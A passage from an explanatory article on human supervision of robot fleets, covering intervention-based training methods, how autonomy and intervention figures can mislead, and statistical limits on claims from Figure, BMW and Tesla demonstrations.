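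The method ranks the robots by whether they are already stuck, how uncertain they are, and how likely they seem to fail. It sends help to the highest-ranked robots and uses that help to train the shared policy. With 100 simulated robots, the return was up to 8.8 times that of other ways of assigning help. But the supervisors in simulation were trained programs, which don't get tired or need time to understand a scene. The physical test was much smaller, with two remote people supervising four robot arms that pushed blocks.

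A ranking of this kind would also be useful outside training. A supervisor with five requests should see the one from a robot beside a hot stove first, even if a robot with a sock sent its request earlier. Ranking can't reduce the total work, so the robot with the sock waits longer.

*Genie Centurion* (2025) puts one person in charge of several real robots that run VLAs. A program called the Task Sentinel judges whether each attempt is succeeding and calls the person if it isn't. The robot then returns to an earlier state, and the person demonstrates how to continue. Success rates were up to 40% higher than with other ways of collecting data, and the system matched their performance with less than half the data. The paper measures human effort by how much useful training data it yields. To work out how many homes one person can cover, a company would instead need to know the minutes of help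 per hour of useful work.

In ARMADA, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran several robots in parallel, with a failure detector called FLOAT that alerted a person only when a run seemed to be going wrong. The detector was nearly 95% accurate on average across four real tasks. Over several rounds of work and retraining, the success rate rose more than four times as much as with earlier methods that learn from human help, and the intervention rate fell by more than twice as much. Those earlier methods usually need someone to watch throughout, so the detector may save more time than the fall in interventions suggests.

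In the queue above, halving each robot's request rate lets one supervisor cover twenty robots with the same wait as ten, if the remaining requests are no harder. But as a robot improves, it learns to handle the easy problems first, so the ones that still reach a person may take longer to solve. If requests become half as frequent but each answer takes 4 minutes instead of 2, ten robots keep the supervisor as busy as before, and the average wait in the simple model doubles from 4 minutes to 8.

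## Corrections as training data

When a supervisor takes over from a robot that is about to knock a cup off a table, she prevents the accident and leaves a recording of what to do in that situation. Developers use such recordings to retrain the robot's policy, as in ARMADA and Genie Centurion. If each correction makes the next one less likely, supervision may eventually become unnecessary.

### Why a correction can teach more than a clean demonstration

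A clean demonstration, in which a person does the task well from start to finish, shows the policy what to do when the hand is on course. It contains few examples of the hand two centimetres too far left, because a skilled demonstrator rarely puts it there. The policy's small errors put the hand there, and the policy's next action is then likely to be worse.

A worst case shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in familiar situations, and gets everything wrong after its first mistake. Over $T$ steps,

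$$\text{expected wrong actions} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]$$

A policy with an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 1% over $T = 100$ steps will take about 37 wrong actions on average if it never recovers from its first mistake, compared with $\varepsilon T$, or 1, if it recovers from each mistake at once. Real policies sometimes recover, but they need examples of recovery, which corrections supply. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell used this idea in DAgger (2011), in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches.

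In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared extra clean demonstrations with data from supervised operation, in which a person took over when necessary. They trained one copy of a policy on each, using equal amounts of data, and tested both on a two-armed robot that inserted a screwdriver bit, folded a towel, hung one up and packed a chain into a box. In 20 unassisted attempts at each task, the copy trained on supervised operation with their system, TIDE, got further and finished more often on all four. Its new data for the screwdriver bit came to 21.6 minutes. The operator had to watch all of it but steered for only about 48 seconds.

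The policy itself produced the other 96% of the data, so the corrections can't account for the whole result. When the researchers trained only on the parts the person controlled, the robot reached 67.5% of the milestones in the bit task. Adding the policy's own movements, with a label showing whether the person or the policy was in control, raised this to 80%. Adding them without the label gave 65%. These differences are small (80% is 32 of 40 milestones, and 67.5% is 27) and come from one task.

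### Who decides when the person takes over

In HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019), the "HG" stands for human-gated: the person decides when to take control. Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used a version for many robots at once, which works like this:

1. Each robot runs the current policy while an operator watches.
2. When the robot goes wrong, she takes over, puts the problem right and hands back control.
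3. The software stores every successful run and marks each frame as hers or the policy's.
4. It trains the policy only on stretches of about one second that she controlled throughout. It skips the first moments after each takeover, when she may still be hesitating or adjusting her grip on the controls.
5. The robots receive the updated policy and carry on.

The training software also leaves out the examples that the policy predicts worst, because some of them are probably mistakes. But as *Learning from Fleet Experience* acknowledges, a large prediction error doesn't prove that the operator was wrong. A correction that differs sharply from the policy's usual behavior may be the most useful one for training.

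HG-DAgger requires somebody to watch throughout. With ThriftyDAgger (Hoque and colleagues, 2021), the robot calls the person when either of two scores, novelty or risk, passes its threshold. Novelty is high when several copies of the policy disagree about what to do, and risk is high when a learned estimate of success is low. The developers set the thresholds to fit a chosen budget of interventions. The person can do other things between calls, but the robot may not call when it makes a confident mistake in a familiar scene, and then it gets no correction to learn from.

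Both methods teach the policy to copy the person. HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from whether it succeeded. It estimates the value $Q$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ from the reward $r$ and the value of what comes next:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

The reward is typically 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so actions that lead to success sooner are worth more. The operator still takes over when the robot stops making progress. HIL-SERL stores her corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and each training batch mixes data from the two stores. The policy can therefore learn from failed runs and find a better movement than the one she showed it.

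Learning by trial and error works best when situations don't vary much. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran HIL-SERL on a simulated task in which an arm fits a square nut onto a peg. HIL-SERL reached 94% success when starting positions varied little and 2% when they varied widely.

### Choosing where to practise

An operator who waits for mistakes has less to do as the policy improves. In one case Ankile and colleagues examined, the policy succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. That implies a failure rate of about 53% in that quarter and under 1% in the rest. If the operator sets out the objects at random, she spends three quarters of her time on starts that the robot can almost always handle.

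Mulligan is a method for choosing where to put the objects in supervised runs. After each round of training, the robot makes about 50 attempts without help. Some of the next supervised runs start exactly where those attempts failed, and the rest start in the least explored positions.

The operator can also record a full demonstration after a correction. If the robot drops a nut on the way to the peg, her correction shows it how to pick up a dropped nut. It is more useful for the robot to learn to carry the nut without dropping it, so she puts everything back and does the whole task herself. In a test with a marker and a holder, the policy succeeded 38% of the time after the first round with these extra demonstrations and 14% without them. By the second round, the rates were nearly equal (47% with and 48% without). Clean demonstrations recorded at the points where the robot fails evidently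 still help, particularly early on.

Ankile and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that put a marker in its holder, threaded a nut onto a peg and pressed a cable into two clips. The final policies' success rates were 34, 10 and 16 percentage points higher than HG-DAgger's on the three tasks, respectively. Some of that gain comes from a second network that selected among the policy's candidate movements. The HG-DAgger policy had no such network. On the cable task, the final policy still seated the cable in only half of the clips.

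Together, however, the robot and its operator completed 98% of the 1,009 supervised runs, and no round fell below 90%. The best practical argument for training during operation is that the work gets done while the policy is still poor.

TIDE retrains the policy during the session and sends the robot a new version after every five saved runs. Each task took less than an hour on eight powerful graphics processors. The final policies did about as well as ones trained after the session on data from an unchanging policy, so the advantage is that improvements arrive sooner. Ankile and colleagues preferred to keep the policy fixed within each round. This has some benefit for the supervisor, because with frequent updates she may learn that the robot tends to miss on the left just before a new version starts missing on the right.

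### Software that does the correcting

Much of the operator's work in HIL-SERL consists of rescuing a robot that is stuck but in no danger. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, give this job to software. A learned model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a value $V$ between 0 and 1, and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate $\epsilon$:

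$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

$K$ is the number of recent steps included in $R$, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. If the robot should gain 0.02 per step and has gained nothing for ten steps, then with equal weights $R$ is 0.14 at a value of 0.3 but only 0.02 at a value of 0.9. A stall therefore raises $R$ much less near the end of the task.

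When the predicted $R$ is high enough, the software searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and finds a good state the robot reached afterwards. A second policy then steers the robot towards a state like that one. This is roughly the rule people followed in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, and it has the same weakness with sudden faults.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, go further by letting the software learn what kind of help to give. It can leave the policy in control, pull the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a programmed routine for the task. Each kind of help carries a small penalty. The software also regularly makes the policy act alone, because a robot that always gets help never practises, and nobody finds out what it can do. These periods get longer after several good ones in a row and shorter after a safety problem.

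Both methods build on HIL-SERL and were tested on the same model of robot arm, each on five tasks. The table gives average success and the human intervention rate, which Deng and colleagues define as the share of training steps that a person controlled. AutoSERL, another automated method, takes its guidance from a single demonstration.

| Method | Success, UniIntervene paper | Human intervention | Success, UniIntervene++ paper | Human intervention |
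|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| AutoSERL | – | – | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

In its own paper, UniIntervene cut human intervention by 57% and raised success by 7 percentage points. In the later paper, it still saved labour but succeeded no more often than HIL-SERL, the baseline. On the whiteboard-wiping task, which both papers used, the HIL-SERL operator intervened in 30.5% of steps in one paper and 63.1% in the other, so a large percentage reduction can partly reflect a baseline operator who intervened often.

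The intervention rates also leave out some human work. UniIntervene's memory holds people's past interventions, and an engineer has to supply the routines that UniIntervene++ calls. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety override, and Deng and colleagues write that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

### Ninety-six robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes the largest of these experiments. Two-armed AgiBot G2 robots learned five table-top tasks, with a separate version of π0 for each. People first demonstrated each task, then corrected the robots using HG-DAgger. In the third and final stage, the robots learned from their own successful runs without further demonstrations or corrections, while people labelled each run a success or a failure, reset the table and watched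 for danger.

The researchers tested every policy without help on two robots not used in training, with 120 trials per task. Six people also did the tasks by teleoperation, 20 times each.

| Task | Robots in last stage | After demonstrations | After corrections | After own successes | People by teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
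| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

The corrections produced the larger gain but took a lot of work. In the phone-packing task, the robots completed 978 runs in this stage, and people controlled 58% of the frames. At two to three minutes a run, people spent roughly 24 hours steering the robots for this one task.

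In the last stage, the robots' failures determine which successes the policy practises. When a run fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It searches the successful runs for the ten most similar stretches, allowing for differences in speed, and adds about a second on either side. Each action chunk $i$ has a priority $w_i$, which the software updates after a failure:

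$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + (\text{share of the chunk inside a matched stretch})$$

It then picks chunks for training in proportion to their priorities. A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. After two failures in a row, a chunk that completely matches both rises to about 2.3, and a chunk that matches neither falls to 0.39. The policy then practises the matched chunk about six times as often as the unmatched one. The policy never copies the failed actions.

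Choosing which successes to copy was essential. With 16 robots packing phones, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the researchers turned off the matching and let the policy copy all successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2%. Ankile and colleagues likewise found that adding a robot's own successes to the human data slightly lowered the success rate in simulation, and in TIDE the policy's movements helped only when they were labelled.

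Improving the phone-packing policy also took a large fleet. Training with four or eight robots left it worse than before, at 50.8% and 70.8%, while 32 robots brought it to 92.5% and 96 to 98.3%. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data.

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts. On average, a fault took one or more robots out of action every 22 minutes. The faults were mostly computing or network problems, with some flat batteries and hardware trouble. A dropped phone counted as a failed attempt, not a fault. The other robots kept working during faults, which took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time.

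Outside the lunch break, about 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment. Faults explain only about one of the 31 idle robots, so most were probably waiting for someone to reset the table. The fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so if resetting and labeling each one took a person 30 seconds, this work would have kept 12 people constantly busy.

### Does supervision remove its own need?

The developers make a serious case for this approach. People correct the robots until they can succeed fairly often, and the robots then produce their own training data. If the guess of twelve people for 96 robots is about right, this takes far fewer people than one operator per robot. Skilled teleoperators are also harder to find than people who can put a phone back on a rack. After the last stage, the robots performed much better than the people who had been steering them, which a policy that only copied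 those people would struggle to do. Tau's plan to phase out its technicians depends on something like this working in homes.

For one task at a fixed workstation, the results largely support the argument. Nobody had to demonstrate another movement to those robots, but people still judged each attempt, put the objects back and watched for danger. Somebody would also have to judge a household robot's attempts, perhaps the owner by pressing a button in an app, and labelling a failure as a success would teach the policy to repeat it. A label that records only success or failure can also reward bad habits. A robot that scrapes a phone while putting it in a box may still be marked successful if the phone ends up inside and the box is closed.

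Each new task also requires new corrections. After demonstrations alone, the phone-packing robots succeeded in 1.7% of trials, so 9,834 attempts would have given them about 160 successes to learn from. At a success rate of 79.2%, the same number of attempts gives almost 7,800 successes. People had to bring the policy up to that level first, and would have to do so again for unpacking a phone. In a home, where the table is never quite the same, the robot may keep meeting situations that need new corrections.

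Rare failures also remain. At the study's average success rate of 97.3%, a robot that did 50 jobs a day would fail more than once a day, and that average comes from only 120 trials per task. With failures this rare, the supervisor gets little practice. She may also be worse than the robot at phone packing, since people succeeded at it only 75% of the time by teleoperation. Bainbridge's objection to asking a person to check a machine that outperforms her begins to apply, although a person can still rescue a robot that is stuck.

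More correction isn't always better. When a single robot supplied all the corrections for assembling the stool, success dropped from 63.3% to 1.7%. The researchers suspect that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. With 16 robots, success reached 63.3%, down from 80% with eight, possibly because people couldn't watch so many properly. Operators' results also varied widely, with one packing the phone successfully in 5 of 20 attempts and two others in 19. As shown earlier, people's corrections often fail to improve on what the robot was doing, so a policy that copies all of them will copy some errors.

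RLIF, a method that Lin and colleagues describe, reduces this risk by learning from when a person steps in. It penalizes what the robot did just before the intervention, so the person's movements don't have to be nearly perfect. It still relies on the person stepping in at the right moments.

### Keeping the robot safe and letting it fail

The operator in HG-DAgger has to prevent accidents and record useful corrections, and these two jobs can conflict. Suppose the robot is carrying a full glass and its hand begins to tilt. If the operator takes over at once, nothing spills, but the recording shows only a slight adjustment, and she doesn't learn whether the robot would have straightened up by itself. If she waits, she may get a much more useful recording, but the glass may spill.

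In principle, she should wait only while

$$p\,H < B$$

where $p$ is the chance that waiting leads to harm she can't undo, $H$ is the cost of that harm and $B$ is the value of what the developers would learn. She has perhaps a second to estimate $p$. In a customer's kitchen, the developer also gets most of $B$ while the customer bears most of $H$. An operator whose employer judges her by the data she collects has a reason to wait too long.

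The way developers select data can encourage an operator to step in early or to let a run fail. TIDE saves only successful runs, so the operator has good reason to step in early, before a failure loses the whole recording. The fleet study needs failures to decide what to practise, and HIL-SERL can learn from them too. If the operator prevents every failure, the developers also have no direct measure of how well the policy performs alone.

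Several of these studies reduce the conflict by separating the two jobs. Ankile and colleagues let the policy fail in unassisted test runs and have the operator help in the others. In the last stage of the fleet study, people watched for danger but never corrected the robots' technique. UniIntervene++ limits how long the policy acts alone, and a human takeover ends that period early.

A developer could do something similar with household robots by letting them fail in a test kitchen, with plastic cups and cold water, and telling operators in real homes to step in as soon as they are worried. Stepping in early would lose some useful recordings from the homes, where robots meet unfamiliar situations. Force and speed limits that work without the operator would recover some of these recordings, because the operator could safely let the robot fumble with a sock for longer, though she would still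 need to step in early when it is handling a full kettle.

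## What a reliability figure says when a person was helping

Ankile and colleagues' robots completed 98% of their supervised runs, but when the final policy worked alone on the cable task, it seated the cable in only half of the clips. The 98% is the success rate of the robots and their operator together. A company could honestly advertise either kind of figure, so a buyer needs to know whether a person helped and how much.

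### Four headlines from the same hundred runs

Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to clear a table, each five minutes long, while a supervisor watches. It finishes 70 of them with no intervention. In another 25, the supervisor steps in once, for 24 seconds, and 22 of those attempts end with a clear table. In the remaining 5, the robot fails and nobody steps in. Two glasses break, one of them in an attempt the robot finished by itself.

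| Measure | Calculation | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted success rate | 92 of 100 runs | "Clears the table 92% of the time" |
| Unassisted success rate | 70 of 100 runs | "Needs no help in 70% of runs" |
| Intervention rate, by time | 10 of 500 minutes | "98% autonomous" |
| Rate of harm | 2 glasses in 100 runs | "Breaks a glass every 50 runs" |

The claim of 98% autonomy sounds the best and is probably the least useful. The supervisor controlled the robot for only ten of the 500 minutes, but she had to watch it the whole time, and she took control at some point during 22 of the 92 successes.

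The unassisted success rate comes closer to measuring the policy, but it also depends on the supervisor. Some of the 25 runs she interrupted might have succeeded without her. The policy's own success rate is 95% if all of them would have succeeded and 70% if none would have. A nervous supervisor who interrupts runs that would have succeeded therefore makes the robot seem less reliable than it is. To measure the policy alone, developers have to run it without help, let a person stop it only to prevent harm, and count every such stop as a failure.

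None of the success rates shows that glasses were broken. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of safety in robotic manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, that a robot can complete a task after unstable grasps, excessive force and near misses. It can also fail safely if it detects the risk early and stops while the situation is still recoverable. To measure the rate of harm, developers therefore have to define harmful events and count them separately, in successful runs as well as failed ones.

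Some researchers build a safety limit into the definition of success. In the test of CompliantVLA-adaptor, one of the methods in the survey, a trial ends in failure if the contact force stays above 30 newtons for three steps in a row, so a robot that squeezes too hard fails even if nothing breaks. But as Kim and colleagues note, the result depends on the threshold and the quality of the sensor, and a limit that suits a saucepan may be too high for a wine glass.

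### Counting interventions

Kim and colleagues give a general formula for the intervention rate. With $N$ runs of $T$ steps each, numbered from 1, it is

$$\rho_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}[m_t = 1]$$

The term $m_t$ is 1 while an intervention, such as a stop or a request for help, is under way, and $\mathbb{I}$ counts those steps. The inner sum gives the share of one run spent under intervention, and the outer sum averages this share over all runs. In the table-clearing example, a quarter of the runs had an intervention, and each intervention took up 8% of its run, so the rate is 2%.

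The same log also gives an intervention rate of 25% of runs, or 3 an hour. All these figures are correct, but none means much without its unit. A rate based on time counts one 20-second takeover the same as ten 2-second ones, although ten interruptions probably demand more of the supervisor. The formula also weights short and long runs equally. If a supervisor steers for half of a one-minute run and none of a nine-minute run, the formula gives 25%, although she steered for only 5% of the total time.

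The rate also depends on what triggers an intervention. If a runtime monitor calls the supervisor, developers can reduce the rate just by raising the monitor's threshold. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the monitor's details and calibration data along with any intervention figures.

Even when the definition of an intervention stays fixed, the intervention rate can fall for several reasons. Suppose a robot makes 10 faults per 100 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of them. Some months later, the company reports that interventions have fallen by half. The numbers in the table are illustrative and exclude needless interventions.

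| Situation | Faults per 100 hours | Share caught | Interventions | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| The robot has improved | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| The supervisor has become less attentive | 10 | 45% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| The tasks have become easier | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The company's log of interventions looks the same in all three later cases. But if the supervisor has become less attentive, she misses eleven times as many faults as she would if the robot had improved. If the tasks have become easier, the home is safer for now, but the robot is no better and will go back to 10 faults when the hard jobs return. Tasks can become easier without anybody intending it, for example when new customers have tidier kitchens than the first ones.

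Two of these causes can also act together. Since people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, a better robot may well make its supervisor less attentive. To separate the causes, the company needs to repeat the same tasks at intervals and insert known faults to test the supervisor. Somebody should also review a random sample of runs in which she didn't intervene, because the intervention log doesn't include the faults she missed.

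### What a clean record can prove

A robot that has never failed in testing may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

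The 3 in the bound $3/n$ comes from the natural logarithm of 20. After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. To claim 99.9% success, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

The fleet study's 99.2% for arranging flowers came from 119 successes in 120 trials, so a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 95.4% to almost 100%. (This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the $3/n$ rule puts the whole 5% at one end.) The trials can't rule out a true rate of 95.4%, at which the robot would fail about once in 22 attempts instead of once in 120, a large difference to a florist.

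The same rule works for time. If nothing goes wrong in $T$ hours, the 95% upper bound is about $3/T$ events an hour, provided the events occur independently. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, has described an hour of fully autonomous package handling (*Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*) and a later 200-hour logistics operation (Infobae, *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama*, 2026). Even if nobody intervened in either, the upper bound would be about three interventions an hour for the first and one every 67 hours for the second. Trials of this length are far too short to confirm the much stricter rates that the safety functions in the next section have to meet.

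*SRT-H* (2025) shows how little a perfect score can prove. A team led by Johns Hopkins University tested a surgical robot on part of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. A high-level policy generated instructions in words, including corrections, and a low-level policy turned them into movements. The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders without human intervention, but these were pig organs outside the body, with no breathing patient or circulating blood. The developers measured the results themselves and published them in *Science Robotics*, a peer-reviewed journal.

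Eight successes in eight attempts give a 95% lower bound of about 69%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 31%. (The $3/n$ shortcut gives 37.5%, because it is only accurate for larger numbers.) The procedure has 17 steps, so somebody could instead advertise 136 steps without an unrecovered failure, which sounds much more convincing. The upper bound per step would then be only 2.2%. But a patient needs all 17 steps to go right, and a 2.2% failure rate per step gives

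$$1 - (1-0.022)^{17} \approx 31\%$$

per procedure, exactly as before. Counting smaller units makes the sample look larger without adding any evidence. The result does show that a learned system can perform this part of the operation by itself, which is impressive. It would take about 300 procedures without a failure to show that it succeeds at least 99% of the time.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

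Figure's test of Helix 2.5, its newest model, is much larger. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote in a post on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robot was working in them "without any new training". The robot had already learned the three chores from data collected elsewhere, as Market Business News explains, so only the homes and objects were new to it.

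According to Infobae, Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners met to within an inch. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the duvet smooth. Figure gave no partial credit and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. For each chore, it used the same fixed version of the policy in all 30 homes.

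The robot completed 56% of the attempts without help. This is a fairly strict measure, since a robot that put away 14 toys out of 15 scored zero. If tidying succeeds 56% of the time and each of 14 toys is equally hard, the success rate per toy is about 96%. Figure could have advertised the 96%, but reporting the rate for the whole chore is more honest. If each chore succeeds 56% of the time independently of the others, an owner who wants all three done every day would get them all on only about 18% of days.

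Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, gives the underlying count of 237 successes in 420 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 52% to 61%. But attempts in the same home share its lighting, furniture and floor. With $m$ attempts per home and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, 420 attempts carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{420}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

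independent ones. If Figure spread the attempts evenly, $m$ is 14. A correlation of 0.1, chosen for illustration, leaves the equivalent of about 183 independent attempts and widens the interval to between 49% and 64%. At the extreme, if every attempt in a home had the same result, there would be only 30 independent results, and the interval would be roughly 39% to 74%. Figure could settle this by publishing the results for each home.

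Most of the publicity concerns a comparison between Helix 2.5 and a second policy. Figure trained both on the same data for the three chores, but first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. The policy without that first step succeeded in 9% of attempts according to Infobae, or 8.3% according to Леви. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, both policies faced the same starting conditions, and the evaluators did not know which one they were scoring. The gap is too wide to plausibly be luck, so the test is good evidence that training on the recordings helps. It is weaker evidence of how the robot would perform in a customer's home, because the rented homes probably had no children, pets or residents in them during the tests.

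The 56% figure also doesn't show the rate of harm. It treats all 183 failed attempts the same, whether the robot ran out of time on the last toy or a person had to stop it before it knocked over a lamp. An owner could reasonably leave the robot alone with the towels if 2 of those failures were safety stops, but she would have to stay in the room if 50 were.

The rule about safety interventions also doesn't cover every kind of help. In one of Figure's videos, a person hands the robot the basket for the toys, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). This help is harmless, but the task would be longer if the robot had to fetch the basket itself. In the same video, the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again without help. A rule that allows such retries is sensible, because an owner cares whether the toy ends up in the basket.

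Figure designed, ran and scored the test itself, and Gulf News notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed the results. Adcock also posted four hours of footage, which is more than is usual in this industry but averages only 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts. The robot took over five minutes to fold four towels, so unless the footage is sped up, it can't show most of the attempts in full. An outside researcher would need recordings of all the attempts to check the score.

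### Figure's pilot at BMW

In 2025 an older Figure robot, Figure 02, spent ten months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where it picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to Market Business News, BMW says the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars and moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. These totals come from the two companies involved and measure how much work the robot did.

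BMW's totals don't show how reliably the robot worked. It moved about 72 parts an hour, or three for each car. At 99% accuracy it would have misplaced about 900 parts, or one every 83 minutes, and at 99.9% about 90, or one every 14 hours. The higher accuracy would be far more useful to a factory, but both rates are consistent with the totals. The totals also don't show how often a worker had to reset the robot or whether somebody watched it throughout, so the amount of human help behind them is unknown.

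The number of cars is the least informative of BMW's figures, since a robot that positions three parts of a car has done only a tiny share of the work of building it. The 1,250 hours are more useful, at least as evidence that the hardware can last. Even if the robot hurt nobody in that time, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be one every 417 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work. BMW had also sensibly put up extra barriers and partitions, so the hours are weak evidence of how safe the robot would be among people.

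### Optimus and the labels on videos

In October 2024 Tesla showed its humanoid robot, Optimus, at its We, Robot event at a film studio in Burbank, California. The robots walked among the guests, chatted with them and served drinks. Elon Musk did not mention in his presentation that people were helping remotely, although one robot told a guest who asked that a human was assisting it. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the prototypes could walk without external control, but that Tesla employees remotely oversaw many of their interactions with guests.

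The event therefore mixed a learned skill with teleoperation. A guest who got the right drink learned that the hand, the arm and the radio link worked, but a person could have chosen the drink and handled the conversation. In the terms of the table-clearing example, the guests saw an assisted success rate and could not estimate the unassisted one. Undisclosed help is particularly misleading in a humanoid, because a person can easily supply the abilities the robot lacks, such as understanding a mumbled request.

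Musk had been clearer about a video he posted in January of that year, in which Optimus folded a shirt. He said in a follow-up post that the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously. People who saw only the video could easily have missed that post, so the label should be on the video itself.

Even an accurate label of "autonomous" leaves a lot out. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reports that an earlier Figure model, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 separate actions and no human intervention. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but according to Infobae, the model relied on data from the same places where the robot would later work, so the demonstration is poor evidence of how the robot would perform in a kitchen it hasn't seen.

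A film also shows one attempt, and viewers rarely know how many others there were. If all 61 actions have to work and each succeeds 97% of the time, the robot completes about 16% of attempts, so a film crew would need six or seven takes on average to record a success. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time still has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 takes. Viewers who don't know the number of takes can learn from a film that the robot is capable of the task, but almost nothing about how often it succeeds. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) makes the same distinction between demonstrated capability and reliability.

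Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* describes a two-minute run as "thousands of consecutive correct decisions". This has the same flaw as counting surgical steps, but to a greater degree. The policy outputs a new command many times a second, each nearly the same as the last. Many of them could be slightly wrong without spoiling the run, because the next command can correct them. The film shows one bedroom tidied once, and a single success is compatible at the 95% level with a success rate as low as 5%.

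### Failures that get past both the policy and the supervisor

People in the home are mainly concerned with the failures that nobody prevents. Let $\lambda$ be the number of failures per hour that the policy would cause if left alone, $n$ the chance that the supervisor notices one in time, and $r$ the chance that her rescue then succeeds. She prevents a failure only if she both notices it and rescues the robot, which has a probability of $nr$. The remaining failures get through at a rate of

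$$\lambda_{\text{through}} = \lambda\,(1-nr)$$

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the policy fails once every ten hours and both chances are 0.9. The supervisor prevents 81% of the failures, so 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019 get through per hour, or one every 53 hours. Now suppose the policy becomes ten times better, but the supervisor notices only half of its failures because they are so rare. The rate is then 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055 per hour, or one every 182 hours. The tenfold improvement in the policy reduces the rate of failures that get through by a factor of only about 3.5.

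| Policy's failures per hour | Noticed in time | Rescued if noticed | One failure gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 53 hours |
| 0.05 | 50% | 90% | 36 hours |
| 0.01 | 50% | 90% | 182 hours |
| 0.01 | 90% | 90% | 526 hours |
| 0.01 | nobody watching | – | 100 hours |

A smaller improvement in the policy can lead to more accidents. If the policy becomes only twice as good and noticing still falls to 50%, one failure gets through every 36 hours instead of every 53. A developer who tested the policy alone would report half as many failures, even though the customer would have about one and a half times as many accidents. With these inputs, 19% of failures originally got through, so the policy must become at least 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times better to ensure that the home is no worse off even if the supervisor stops none of them.

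The chance of noticing a failure can also fall while the supervisor stays just as alert. Developers usually fix the common, visible failures first, such as a robot stalling in front of a drawer. The remaining failures may be too quick for anyone to catch, such as a glass slipping from the gripper. In that case, reminding the supervisor to concentrate will not help.

The formula also slightly overstates the benefit of supervision, because it assumes that supervisors never cause a failure. If a supervisor intervenes needlessly once an hour and spoils the task in 1% of those cases, she adds 0.01 failures per hour. In the first row of the table, this would raise the total to 0.029 per hour, or one failure every 34 hours.

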